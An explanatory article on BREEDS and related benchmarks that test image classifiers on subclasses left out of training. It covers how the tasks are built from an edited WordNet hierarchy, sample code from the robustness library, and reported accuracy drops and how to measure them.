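# Testing classifiers on subclasses they were not trained on: BREEDS and related benchmarks

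## What does it mean to test a classifier on unseen subclasses?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal parameters until its answers fit a large collection of labelled photographs, called the training set. They then measure its accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, on a separate test set. Normally the test set contains new photographs of the same kinds of things, so if the training set has spaniels under "dog", the test set does too. A small family of benchmarks instead keeps the same labels but changes the varieties under each label between training and testing.

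*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced four such benchmarks. One of them, Living-17, has 17 animal categories, including "bear". The training photographs of bears show sloth bears and American black bears, while the test photographs show brown bears and ice bears (the dataset's name for polar bears). In both cases the classifier has to choose "bear" over "dog", "wolf" and the 14 other categories, but never has to name the species. Both training species are mostly black, so a classifier that relied on dark fur could pass an ordinary test, with new photographs of the same two species, and still fail on polar bears.

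Broad categories such as "bear" are superclasses, and the narrower categories within them, such as "brown bear", are subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues call a subclass a "subpopulation", and some later authors call it a "subtype". A hierarchy split divides the subclasses of every superclass into a training part and a test part that share no subclasses. Data from the training part is called the source, and data from the test part, which has the same superclass labels, is called the target.

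### ImageNet and WordNet

Santurkar and colleagues regrouped the existing categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs that dates from 2009, so they did not need to take new photographs. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a lexical database of English that researchers at Princeton began in 1985.

The unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one concept, such as "church, church building". A word with two meanings belongs to two synsets, so there is one "crane" for the bird and another for the machine. Links of the form "is a kind of" join the noun synsets into a hierarchy: a dog is a kind of canine, a canine is a kind of carnivore, and the chain runs on through "mammal" and "animal" to "entity" at the top. These links make a hierarchy split cheap. Anyone who has photographs with narrow labels can follow the links up to a common ancestor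 and use that ancestor as the superclass, without collecting a single new image. (The links follow the meanings of words and not the looks of things, so Santurkar and colleagues had to edit the hierarchy first.)

To fill the synsets, ImageNet's creators gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and web searches, then paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Researchers call it ImageNet-21K or, rounding up, ImageNet-22K. Much of the field uses a smaller set, ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. The labels for its 100,000 test images are not public, so researchers normally test on the validation images.

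The thousand classes in ImageNet-1K come from a yearly competition, whose organisers chose them so that no class is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. The dataset can therefore contain "brown bear" and "sloth bear" but not "bear", which leaves "bear" available as a superclass.

A subclass counts as unseen because of its label, and ImageNet's labels are imperfect. Two of the faults that *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes affect BREEDS tasks. The class "tiger cat", which should contain striped domestic cats, is one of the two training subclasses of "domestic cat" in Living-17. The vision model OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of its training images as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues trust that figure as an estimate of how many really are tigers. ImageNet also has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", which most people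 now regard as the same object, and OpenCLIP classified 44.6% of the "laptop" images as "notebook". In the BREEDS task Non-living-26, "laptop" is in the source and "notebook" is in the target, so the supposedly unseen subclass contains largely the same kind of object as the training data. The first fault probably makes classification harder, because tigers in the training data blur the category "domestic cat", and the second probably makes it easier, because the model has already trained on laptops.

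### The formal definition

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, put the definition in set notation. Let K be the set of all subclasses and J the set of superclasses, of which there are at least two. A function g assigns each subclass to exactly one superclass, so g(brown bear) = bear. The split divides K into S, the seen subclasses, and U, the unseen ones. Every subclass falls into one of the two and none into both. The split must also satisfy

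g(S) = g(U) = J

Every superclass must have at least one seen subclass and one unseen subclass, so it needs at least two. The model would have no training examples for a superclass missing from g(S), even though it was supposed to predict that label, and one missing from g(U) would go untested.

The model trains on photographs from S, each labeled with its superclass. For a test photograph of subclass y, a prediction is correct if it equals g(y). Source accuracy is the model's accuracy on new photographs from S, and target accuracy is its accuracy on photographs from U. Source accuracy is the control because it already includes errors that arise because the photographs are new. The accuracy drop is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points. The relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy.

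Su and colleagues also require that no images from U be used to learn the network's features, train its classifier or choose which version of the model to keep, because otherwise the subclasses in U would not be unseen.

This example is a smaller version of their illustration with vehicles and animals. The "vehicle" class contains the subclasses airplane and ship, and the "animal" class contains bird and deer. Airplane and bird are in S, and ship and deer are in U. If the classifier learns the rule "animal if it has feathers, otherwise vehicle", it labels every airplane and bird correctly, so source accuracy is 100%. It also labels ships correctly, but it labels deer as vehicles because they have no feathers. With equal numbers of ships and deer, target accuracy is 50%, the accuracy drop is 50 points and relative accuracy is 0.5.

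The rule "animal if it has eyes, otherwise vehicle" would have scored 100% on both halves. But the training labels don't favour it over the other rule, because both rules give the same answer for every airplane and every bird. Which rule a network learns depends on its design and training, so the test provides information about networks as well as data.

The choice of split also matters. If deer had been in the training set and birds held out, the feather rule would have failed during training and the classifier would have learned a different rule. There are four ways to split these subclasses with one from each superclass in S and the other in U, and there is no reason to expect all four to be equally hard. Putting airplane and ship in S and both animals in U would not be a hierarchy split, because "animal" would then have no training examples.

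### How the test differs from its neighbours

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Hierarchy splits are one kind of distribution shift and are easily confused with other kinds.

Corruption benchmarks degrade an image without changing its subject. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. In a hierarchy split, the images stay clear but show subclasses that were not in the training data, such as another species of bear, so image quality does not reveal the change. Su and colleagues trace this held-out-subclass setting to an appendix of the ImageNet-C paper.

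A second related setting changes the proportions of subgroups that are all present in training. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then does badly on the rare combinations. To address this, Sagawa and colleagues use group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the model to reduce its error on whichever group is currently worst. The method can do this for waterbirds on land because the training set includes some examples of them.

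In a hierarchy split, the training set contains no images of the test subclasses. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the training data as a mixture of groups with weights α, and the test data as a mixture of the same groups with weights β. Subpopulation shift is any change from α to β. A hierarchy split is the extreme case, in which α is zero for every unseen subclass and β is zero for every seen one. Group DRO can guard against any re-weighting of the groups in its training data, but a group with no training images contributes no training error for it to reduce. The paper therefore lists Living-17 under "attribute generalization", its term for subgroups absent from training, and Waterbirds under its headings for skewed proportions and spurious correlations. Although the literature describes both datasets as subpopulation shift, a method's success on one is weak evidence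 about the other.

Zero-shot learning also tests a model on categories missing from training, but the model must name those categories. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) defines the task by two lists of classes with no overlap, one for training and one for testing. In the generalized version, the model must choose among the classes on both lists. In a zero-shot version of the bear test, a model trained without polar bears would have to answer "polar bear". Photographs of other animals cannot teach the model that name, so it also gets side information, often a table of attributes for every class, such as whether the animal is white or furry. One early method predicts the attributes of a photograph and then picks the class that fits them best. A hierarchy split needs no such table, because the model has already trained on the label it must give.

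One warning from zero-shot research does apply here. Xian and colleagues object to taking image features from a network pretrained on the test classes, since feature extraction is part of training. "Brown bear" is itself an ImageNet-1K class, so a network pretrained on all of ImageNet-1K has already trained on images labeled "brown bear". Its score on Living-17 would mean something different from the score of a network trained from scratch.

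Out-of-distribution detection is a different task from classifying unseen subclasses. A detector scores each image and flags those that score below a threshold. In the classic form of the task, it should flag images that belong to none of the known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) assembled 31,807 images for this purpose from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, with subjects from fried eggs to capacitors. A Living-17 classifier should decline to label a capacitor, because none of its classes fits, but it should still label a polar bear as a bear.

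The border between the two tasks is not always clear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier that is trained only on the classes "dog" and "vehicle" and then receives a photograph of a cat. The cat belongs to neither class, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is an animal. The researchers judged it unclear whether such images should count as out-of-distribution, and tried to keep them out of their dataset. A hierarchy split removes the ambiguity by definition, because if the training label was "animal", the cat is an unseen subclass of a known class. Whether a photograph shows a new class therefore depends on the list of labels as well as on the photograph. For example, a polar bear is a new class for a model with the labels "sloth bear" and "American black bear", but it belongs to a known class if the model has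 the label "bear".

### Why the question matters in practice

No training set contains every variety of the things it covers, and it can miss most of them. For one experiment, Su and colleagues sorted ImageNet's synsets into 25 broad categories. These included 383 subclasses from ImageNet-1K, the standard training set, and another 3,872 found only in the full ImageNet. ImageNet-1K therefore has about 9% of the full ImageNet's subclasses in those categories. Its coverage is also uneven, since 117 of the 383 are kinds of dog.

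Some categories also gain new subclasses after training ends. Su and colleagues give the example of biodiversity monitoring, where a classifier will keep encountering newly catalogued species from a known genus or family. A classifier that predicts the genus should still be correct on a new species within a known genus. They simulate this with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological taxonomy, by training on 3,427 species from 25 orders and holding out another 3,427 from the same orders. The approach suits cases where the broad category matters more than the exact variety, but is of little use to someone who needs to identify the species.

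Santurkar and colleagues have wider uses in mind, such as self-driving cars in unexpected weather and medical models that encounter different diagnostic setups. These examples stretch the idea somewhat. A pedestrian in snow is not a subclass of pedestrian in the way that a polar bear is a subclass of bear in WordNet, and the change may be more like the fog in ImageNet-C. A model that copes with new species would plausibly also cope better with new weather or new scanners, but that is a separate empirical claim, which a score on held-out bears does not establish.

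## How are the BREEDS tasks built from ImageNet and WordNet?

Santurkar and colleagues first edited the WordNet hierarchy by hand. They then picked a depth in the edited hierarchy, took the nodes at that depth as superclasses, and divided the ImageNet classes beneath each one into source and target classes.

### Why WordNet does not work as it stands

Santurkar and colleagues describe three problems that WordNet's grouping by meaning causes for object recognition.

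Some WordNet nodes stand for abstract ideas, often about what an object is for. Umbrellas and roofs, for example, are both kinds of "covering". If "covering" were a superclass, with umbrellas in the source and roofs in the target, a network's failure on the roofs would not mean it had learned too narrow an idea of what coverings look like, because coverings have no common look.

The level of detail in WordNet also varies. The part below "dog" is 25 times as large as the part below "cat". "Beagle" is three steps below "dog" (through "hunting dog" and "hound"), while "Siamese cat" is one step below "domestic cat". Depth is therefore a poor guide to how specific a category is, and a rule such as "take every node five steps from the top" returns broad categories in one part of the hierarchy and narrow ones in another.

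A WordNet node can have more than one parent. For example, "dog" is listed under both "canine" and "domestic animal". The hierarchy for the 2010 ImageNet competition had 1,676 nodes, with up to three parents each, according to a dataset page from Inria, the French computer science institute. If both parents of "dog" became superclasses, a photograph of a dog would have two correct labels, and a classifier that must give a single answer could be marked wrong for choosing one of them.

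### What automatic clustering produces

Earlier researchers had grouped ImageNet's classes automatically, with no manual editing. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) made coarser label sets from WordNet in two ways to test whether a network needs fine-grained labels to learn features that are useful for other tasks.

Their bottom-up method merges all leaves (nodes with nothing beneath them) that share a parent into that parent, then repeats the step on the smaller hierarchy. This can produce 18 label sets, of which they used five, with 918, 753, 486, 79 and 9 classes. The top-down method cuts the hierarchy at a fixed distance from the root and produces only three label sets, with 127, 10 and 2 classes.

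Both sets inherit WordNet's uneven depth. Of the 127 classes in the top-down set, 65 are original ImageNet classes with no subclasses to divide, so at most 62 could take part in a hierarchy split. This did not matter to Huh and colleagues, who only needed labels for pretraining. Their network scored 55.5 on an object detection benchmark after pretraining with the 127 coarse classes, compared with 58.3 after pretraining with all 1,000.

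Uneven groups are a bigger problem for a hierarchy split. Santurkar and colleagues examined a bottom-up grouping with 36 superclasses and listed sample members of the six largest. "Organism" includes the entire animal kingdom, from the thunder snake to the golden retriever, while "produce" includes only fruit and vegetables. "Covering" includes window shades, pajamas and football helmets. The size of the shift would vary greatly between superclasses, because an unseen organism might be a completely different kind of animal, while an unseen item of produce is just another fruit or vegetable.

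The groups also overlap. "Covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet classes, and random samples of 20 members from each share four: diaper, bow tie, jersey and knee pad. If each superclass were split at random separately, bow ties could end up in the source as a "covering" and in the target as a "commodity". The network would then get bow ties wrong because it had learned to label them "covering".

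### How the researchers edited the hierarchy

Santurkar and colleagues edited WordNet according to two principles. Nodes should be grouped by visual characteristics rather than by abstract relationships such as function. Nodes of similar specificity, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", should be the same distance from the root, however finely WordNet divides them.

They used four operations:

- **Collapse node** deletes a node and connects each of its parents to each of its children. It removes a needless layer without detaching anything.
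- **Insert node above** adds a dummy parent, which pushes a node one level further down.
- **Delete node** removes a node together with all its links. It gets rid of abstract nodes such as "covering".
- **Add edge** connects a node to a parent, which gives the children of a deleted node somewhere to go.

The trees below show all four on a small, simplified example. The numbers count steps from "entity".

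Before:

```
entity
├── living thing
│   ├── plant
│   │   └── flower (3)
│   │       └── daisy
│   └── animal
│       └── mammal
│           └── dog (4)
│               └── hound
│                   ├── beagle
│                   └── bloodhound
└── artifact
    ├── covering
    │   ├── umbrella
    │   └── tile roof
    ├── accessory
    └── man-made structure
```

After:

```
entity
├── living thing
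│   ├── plant
│   │   └── (dummy node)
│   │       └── flower (4)
│   │           └── daisy
│   └── animal
│       └── mammal
│           └── dog (4)
│               ├── beagle
│               └── bloodhound
└── artifact
    ├── accessory
    │   └── umbrella
    └── man-made structure
        └── tile roof
```

Collapsing "hound" attaches the two breeds directly to "dog". Inserting a dummy node above "flower" moves it to the same depth as "dog", so a cut at depth 4 now returns both. Deleting "covering" leaves "umbrella" and "tile roof" without a parent, so new edges place "umbrella" under "accessory" and "tile roof" under "man-made structure", their superclasses in Entity-13.

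The researchers also removed some ImageNet classes that did not fit naturally anywhere in the hierarchy. The finished hierarchy is a tree in which each node has only one parent, so superclasses at the same level cannot overlap.

The researchers made these edits by examining the hierarchy themselves and did not use a measure of visual similarity to decide where classes belonged. Some placements are debatable. For example, Entity-30 puts "maillot", which can mean a swimsuit or a pair of tights, under "footwear". The researchers separately asked people to judge the groupings.

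### From the tree to a task

Santurkar and colleagues then build a task using a procedure that takes as input the hierarchy, a root, a level and a number of subclasses per superclass.

1. Collect every node at the chosen level that lies below the chosen root. These are the candidate superclasses.
2. For each candidate, list the leaves below it, which are original ImageNet classes. Drop the candidate if it has fewer leaves than the required number.
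3. From each remaining superclass, draw the required number of leaves at random.
4. Put half of the drawn leaves in the source and the other half in the target.
5. Gather the photographs of all the source leaves and replace each narrow label with the superclass label. Do the same for the target.

For Living-17, the root is "living thing", the level is 5, and each superclass has four subclasses. ImageNet-1K has exactly four kinds of bear, so "bear" qualifies and step 3 keeps all four. Only their split is random, with two going into the source and two into the target. "Dog" has more than a hundred breeds, from which bloodhound and Pekinese were drawn for the source, and Great Pyrenees and papillon for the target. "Flower" is at the same level as "dog" in the edited tree, but it is missing from Living-17 because ImageNet-1K has fewer than four kinds of flower.

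Requiring more subclasses per superclass gives the network more variety to learn from and tests it on more unseen subclasses, but fewer superclasses qualify. For example, requiring six would have excluded bears from Living-17.

Fixing the number of subclasses per superclass keeps the task roughly balanced. Otherwise, "dog" would contribute about thirty times as many photographs as "bear", and a network could score well by recognizing dogs well.

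Santurkar and colleagues list symmetry among the method's advantages: because subclasses are assigned at random, they expect the resulting tasks to be of comparable difficulty. This is reasonable on average, but the published Living-17 is only one random split. Even with its 68 subclasses fixed, each superclass's four subclasses can be split between source and target, two each, in six ways, so there are 6^17, or about 17 trillion, possible versions of the task.

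One experiment suggests that the choice of which subclasses to train on and which to test on can greatly affect the results. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) describes a custom ImageNet task with ten animal categories, each with three subclasses for training and three for testing. A second version swaps the two sets. With standard training, the accuracy of an 18-layer network fell 35 points in the first version, from 84.8% on the training subclasses to 49.5% on the test subclasses. In the second version it fell 22 points, from 77.7% to 55.5%, even though the categories and the 60 subclasses were the same. This is only one pair of small tasks, but it is a reason not to give much weight to small differences in results between BREEDS tasks.

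Resampling cannot always bring in new subclasses. The same paper includes resampled versions of Living-17, but "wolf" has only four subclasses (coyote, red wolf, white wolf and timber wolf), so resampling can only move them between the training and test sets.

### The four published tasks

The published tasks differ mainly in how broad their superclasses are. Level numbers start from the top of the whole hierarchy, even for the two tasks with a narrower root, so a lower number means broader superclasses with more subclasses. The table lists the settings Santurkar and colleagues chose and the number of subclasses on each side of the split.

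| Task | Root | Level | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Source subclasses | Target subclasses | Example superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | entity | 3 | 13 | 20 | 130 | 130 | mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | entity | 4 | 30 | 8 | 120 | 120 | carnivore, footwear |
| Living-17 | living thing | 5 | 17 | 4 | 34 | 34 | bear, parrot |
| Non-living-26 | non-living thing | 5 | 26 | 4 | 52 | 52 | hat, truck |

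Five of the Entity-13 superclasses are animals or plants (mammal, bird, reptile, arthropod and produce), and the other eight are kinds of object, such as "craft" and "wheeled vehicle". Superclasses at level 3 are broad. For example, the source subclasses of "craft" include airliner, speedboat and space shuttle, and its target subclasses include canoe, balloon and submarine.

Entity-30 goes one level down. "Reptile" disappears, and its place goes to "serpentes" (snakes) and "saurian" (lizards). "Produce" gives way to "fruit" and "vegetable".

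All 17 superclasses in Living-17 are kinds of animals, about as specific as everyday words. Four are reptiles or amphibians (salamander, turtle, lizard and snake), and the other 13 include spider, parrot, fox and monkey.

 

Non-living-26 covers objects at a similar level of detail, such as "bottle", "chair" and "skirt", plus one vegetable, "squash".

The edited tree is still somewhat uneven. The second principle equalises the depth of nodes but not the number of leaves beneath them, and step 3 draws from the leaves. Since ImageNet-1K has so many dog breeds, dogs fill many of the places in the broad animal superclasses. Nine of the 20 mammals in Entity-13 are dogs, including six of the ten in the target. In Entity-30, the source subclasses of "carnivore" are a ferret and three dogs, including a greyhound, while the target subclasses are all dogs (a retriever, an otterhound, a Shih-Tzu and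 a Boston bull). A network tested on "carnivore" never has to recognise a cat or a bear as one, so this superclass tests a much narrower shift than its name suggests.

The tasks also overlap, so a network trained on one task and reused for another may be tested on subclasses it was trained on. For example, the African grey parrot and "notebook" are both source subclasses in Entity-13, but the parrot is a target subclass in Living-17 and "notebook" is a target subclass in Non-living-26.

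### How many images a task contains

ImageNet-1K has at most 1,300 training images and exactly 50 validation images per class. Santurkar and colleagues keep this training/validation split and pool the images of the classes in each superclass. Each BREEDS task therefore has separate training and test sets for the source and for the target.

Living-17 has 34 source subclasses with 1,300 training images each, or 44,200 in total. Yang and colleagues divide these into 39,780 for training and 4,420 for choosing between versions of a model. Their test set has 1,700 images, 50 for each of the 34 target subclasses. Researchers can measure source accuracy on 1,700 other validation images, from the source subclasses. The basic test doesn't use the target subclasses' training images, but researchers use them when they retrain a network's last layer.

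By the same arithmetic, the target test sets contain 6,500 images for Entity-13, 6,000 for Entity-30 and 2,600 for Non-living-26.

These test sets are small by ImageNet's standards. At an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error on Living-17's 1,700 target images is about 1.2 percentage points. Each superclass has only 100 of those images, so the standard error for a single superclass is nearly 5 points. These standard errors reflect chance variation in which photographs were sampled but not in which subclasses were assigned to the target, and each superclass has only two target subclasses.

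The source and target photographs both come from ImageNet, where the same people collected and labelled them in the same way, so differences in collection should contribute little to the accuracy drop. Hendrycks and Dietterich had instead taken their unseen subclasses from outside ImageNet-1K, and those classes were no longer publicly available when Santurkar and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Building a new task with the published code

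The researchers released their method in robustness, a Python library. Its guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, explains how to load the four published tasks or build new ones. Three small files contain the edited hierarchy: one lists the dataset's classes, one the parent-child links, and one the node names.

The following code builds a new task from living things, with six subclasses per superclass:

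```python
from robustness import datasets
from robustness.tools.breeds_helpers import setup_breeds
from robustness.tools.breeds_helpers import BreedsDatasetGenerator

setup_breeds(info_dir)              # fetch the edited hierarchy
generator = BreedsDatasetGenerator(info_dir)

superclasses, subclass_split, label_map = generator.get_superclasses(
    level=4,                        # depth of the superclasses
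    Nsubclasses=6,                  # subclasses per superclass
    split="rand",                   # random source/target split
    ancestor="n00004258",           # root: living things
    balanced=True)                  # same number in every superclass

source_classes, target_classes = subclass_split
source = datasets.CustomImageNet(data_dir, source_classes)
target = datasets.CustomImageNet(data_dir, target_classes)

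train_loader, source_test = source.make_loaders(num_workers, batch_size)
_, target_test = target.make_loaders(num_workers, batch_size)
```

The user supplies `info_dir`, the folder for the hierarchy files, and `data_dir`, the ImageNet folder. The function `get_superclasses` carries out steps 1 to 4, and `CustomImageNet` carries out step 5. If the user leaves `Nsubclasses` empty, `get_superclasses` uses the size of the smallest superclass, which keeps every superclass but may leave each with very few subclasses. The `split` argument also accepts "good" and "bad", for deliberately easier and harder splits, or nothing, which leaves the subclasses undivided. For a published task, one call such as `make_living17(info_dir, split="rand")` replaces the call to `get_superclasses`.

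The last line above differs from the guide's example, which creates the target loader from `dataset_source`. Anyone who copies the guide's line will test the network on source images twice and find almost no accuracy drop, however badly the network does on unseen subclasses. The guide also calls one example split "less adversarial", although the code passes "rand", which selects a random split.

*Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* describes a second tool in the library, `ImageNetHierarchy`, that is easy to confuse with this one. It builds superclasses from WordNet's own list of links, without the BREEDS edits.

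### What people decide and what the code decides

Santurkar and colleagues decided how to edit the hierarchy, including which ImageNet classes to leave out, and chose the root, level and number of subclasses for each task. The remaining steps are automated: the code finds the superclasses, drops the small ones, selects the subclasses, splits them and relabels the photographs.

This division limits how much the researchers' preferences could shape the results. They could decide that polar bears belong under "bear", but with a random split they did not choose to hold out polar bears. However, a different team applying the same two principles might well have drawn different category boundaries, and every task built from the edited tree uses the boundaries this team drew.

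### What the method needs from another dataset

The procedure can be applied to datasets other than ImageNet if they have narrow labels, a hierarchy that groups those labels into broader categories, and at least two narrow classes in every category. Santurkar and colleagues name CIFAR-100, Pascal VOC, OpenImages and COCO-Stuff as candidates, and suggest that the approach could also extend to object detection and text.

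A ready-made hierarchy may still need editing. CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. Its "vehicles 1" group includes buses and trains, while "vehicles 2" includes streetcars and tanks. If streetcars were in the target, a network could reasonably put them with the buses and trains, and the test would count that as an error. Pascal VOC sorts 20 classes into four groups, but the "person" group has only one class, so there is nothing to hold out.

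## How far does accuracy fall on unseen subclasses?

On the four BREEDS tasks, a standard 50-layer network correctly labels about 90% of new photographs of subclasses it was trained on. Its accuracy falls to between 42% and 62% on subclasses left out of training. Researchers had measured similar drops in accuracy two years before BREEDS, using icons and very small photographs.

### Earlier tests on icons and small photographs

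In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) called the ability to classify unseen subclasses "subtype robustness" and tested it on three datasets.

ICONS-50 contains 10,000 icons from companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, sorted into 50 broad classes. Researchers held out 50 subtypes, such as the ducks in the class "bird", and trained three common network designs on the remaining icons to predict the broad class. On the held-out subtypes, a ResNet scored 57.5%, a DenseNet 58.7% and a ResNeXt 60.0%. Random guessing among 50 classes would score about 2%.

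To check that the networks had enough training data, the researchers ran an ordinary classification test on the same collection. Many icons exist in several versions, such as the football that Google redrew for different releases of Android. When the researchers held out one version of these icons and trained on the others, the three networks scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. This test was easy, because a redrawn football resembles the old one more closely than one photograph of a spaniel resembles another. The difference of almost 40 points between the two tests therefore probably overstates how much accuracy falls because the subtypes are new.

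The same networks also did poorly on familiar subjects in an unfamiliar style. After training without any Microsoft icons, the ResNet scored 58.3% on them, the ResNeXt 51.8% and the DenseNet 48.5%. The ResNet did best of the three here but worst on new subtypes, although differences of one or two points on 50 held-out subtypes may be noise.

Techniques that helped networks recognize icons drawn in a new style did much less to help them recognize new subtypes, such as a duck as a bird. Shake-shake regularization randomly varies how much each parallel branch of a network contributes during training. It raised the ResNeXt's accuracy from 51.8% to 76.0% on the new style, but only from 60.0% to 63.6% on new subtypes. A network that processes an image at several scales beat the DenseNet by almost 17 points on style, but the two differed by less than a point on subtypes.

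Hendrycks and Dietterich also used CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes of five subtypes each. They held out one, two, three or four subtypes from every broad class, trained a network on the rest, and averaged the results over the four conditions. Average accuracy fell from 86.8% on subtypes the network had trained on to 40.3% on held-out ones. Guessing would score 5%. The average combines conditions of very different difficulty, because the network trained on four subtypes per broad class when one was held out but on only one when four were held out.

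For the remaining test, which used ImageNet photographs, the researchers chose 25 broad types by hand, such as "bear", "fungus" and "vehicle". They took networks already trained on ImageNet-1K, adapted them to predict the 25 types, and tested them on subtypes found in the full ImageNet but not in ImageNet-1K. The classifiers did noticeably worse on unseen subtypes, though the researchers plotted the results without listing the numbers. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the test with a network trained from scratch, accuracy fell from 91.0% on seen subtypes to 60.7% on unseen ones. The 2019 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper dropped the tests on icons and CIFAR-100 and kept only the ImageNet one.

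### Standard training on the BREEDS tasks

Unlike the pretrained networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet test, the networks in BREEDS start from random weights and learn only the superclass labels.

Santurkar and colleagues first trained six networks in the standard way, minimizing average error on the source data without any method for improving robustness. The networks were AlexNet, an influential design from 2012, and the later VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, whose names include their number of layers. They trained each network until it stopped improving, which took 300 passes through the data for Entity-13 and Entity-30 and 450 for the two smaller tasks. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. "Chance" is the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of superclasses.

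| Task | Chance (%) | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 7.7 | 91.5 ± 0.6 | 62.5 ± 1.2 | 29.1 | 0.68 |
| Entity-30 | 3.3 | 89.3 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 38.1 | 0.57 |
| Living-17 | 5.9 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 2.4 | 34.2 | 0.63 |
| Non-living-26 | 3.8 | 88.1 ± 1.3 | 41.8 ± 1.9 | 46.3 | 0.47 |

The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded accuracies. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers estimated by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results with replacement and recalculating the accuracy each time. The drops are many times larger than these intervals.

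On Living-17, ResNet-50 mislabels about 129 of the 1,700 test photographs from subclasses it was trained on, and about 710 of the 1,700 from unseen subclasses. The shift has little effect on people, so the photographs of unseen subclasses are not simply too hard to classify.

Target accuracy is still far above chance. In Non-living-26, where the drop is largest, ResNet-50 is right about 11 times as often as random guessing. It must therefore have learned something about hats and trucks that extends beyond the kinds in its training data. These figures are averages over superclasses, and models do much worse on some than on others.

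More layers did not reliably help. The next table shows source accuracy followed by target accuracy for the three ResNets.

| Task | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 90.9 → 61.5 | 91.8 → 63.5 | 91.5 → 62.5 |
| Entity-30 | 87.9 → 50.0 | 88.8 → 51.7 | 89.3 → 51.2 |
| Living-17 | 92.0 → 58.2 | 92.8 → 59.7 | 92.4 → 58.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 → 41.9 | 89.6 → 43.0 | 88.1 → 41.8 |

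ResNet-34 has the highest target accuracy in all four tasks, but its lead over ResNet-50 is at most 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error for each task. The results do not establish that 34 layers are better than 50, but there is also no evidence here that the extra layers help.

In 2026, Su and colleagues retrained networks on two of the BREEDS tasks and found similar drops. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%. They found smaller drops, of 7 to 13 points, on unseen iNaturalist species.

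### Two ways to measure the loss

The accuracy drop is a model's source accuracy minus its target accuracy, which gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred photographs. Relative accuracy is target accuracy divided by source accuracy, which gives the share of source accuracy that the model keeps. If two models lose the same share of their accuracy, the one with higher source accuracy has the larger drop. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 45% and one that falls from 60% to 30% both keep half their accuracy, but their drops are 45 and 30 points.

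This matters when researchers compare training methods, because a method can change source accuracy as well as target accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Non-living-26 with several methods, including adding random noise to the training images and using "stylized" images, which keep the outlines of a photograph but take their colours and textures from a painting. The table compares these two methods with standard training.

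| Training | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.1 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 0.475 |
| Gaussian noise | 78.1 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 0.450 |
| Stylized images | 71.4 | 30.6 | 40.9 | 0.428 |

The two measures rank the three models in opposite orders. The stylized model has the smallest drop but the lowest relative accuracy, and the reverse is true of the standard model. Training on stylized images lowered target accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the drop shrank only because source accuracy fell even further. The drop alone could therefore misleadingly suggest that stylized images made the network more robust.

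A short calculation shows when such disagreements occur. Suppose model B has a source accuracy Δs points higher than model A's and a target accuracy Δt points higher. B has the smaller drop if

Δt / Δs > 1

and B has the higher relative accuracy if

Δt / Δs > t_A / s_A

where t_A and s_A are A's target and source accuracy. When A loses accuracy on the target, t_A / s_A is below 1, so the second condition is easier to meet. The measures disagree whenever Δt / Δs lies between t_A / s_A and 1. With the stylized model as A and the standard model as B, Δs is 16.7 and Δt is 11.3, so the ratio is 0.68. That lies between the stylized model's relative accuracy of 0.43 and 1, and the rankings reverse.

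Santurkar and colleagues compare training methods by relative accuracy because it accounts for changes in source accuracy. It corrects the mistake in this example, but it can also mislead. A classifier that guesses at random among the 26 superclasses scores 3.8% on both source and target, so its accuracy drop is zero and its relative accuracy is 1, the best possible value if target accuracy never exceeds source accuracy. Both measures therefore need to be read alongside target accuracy.

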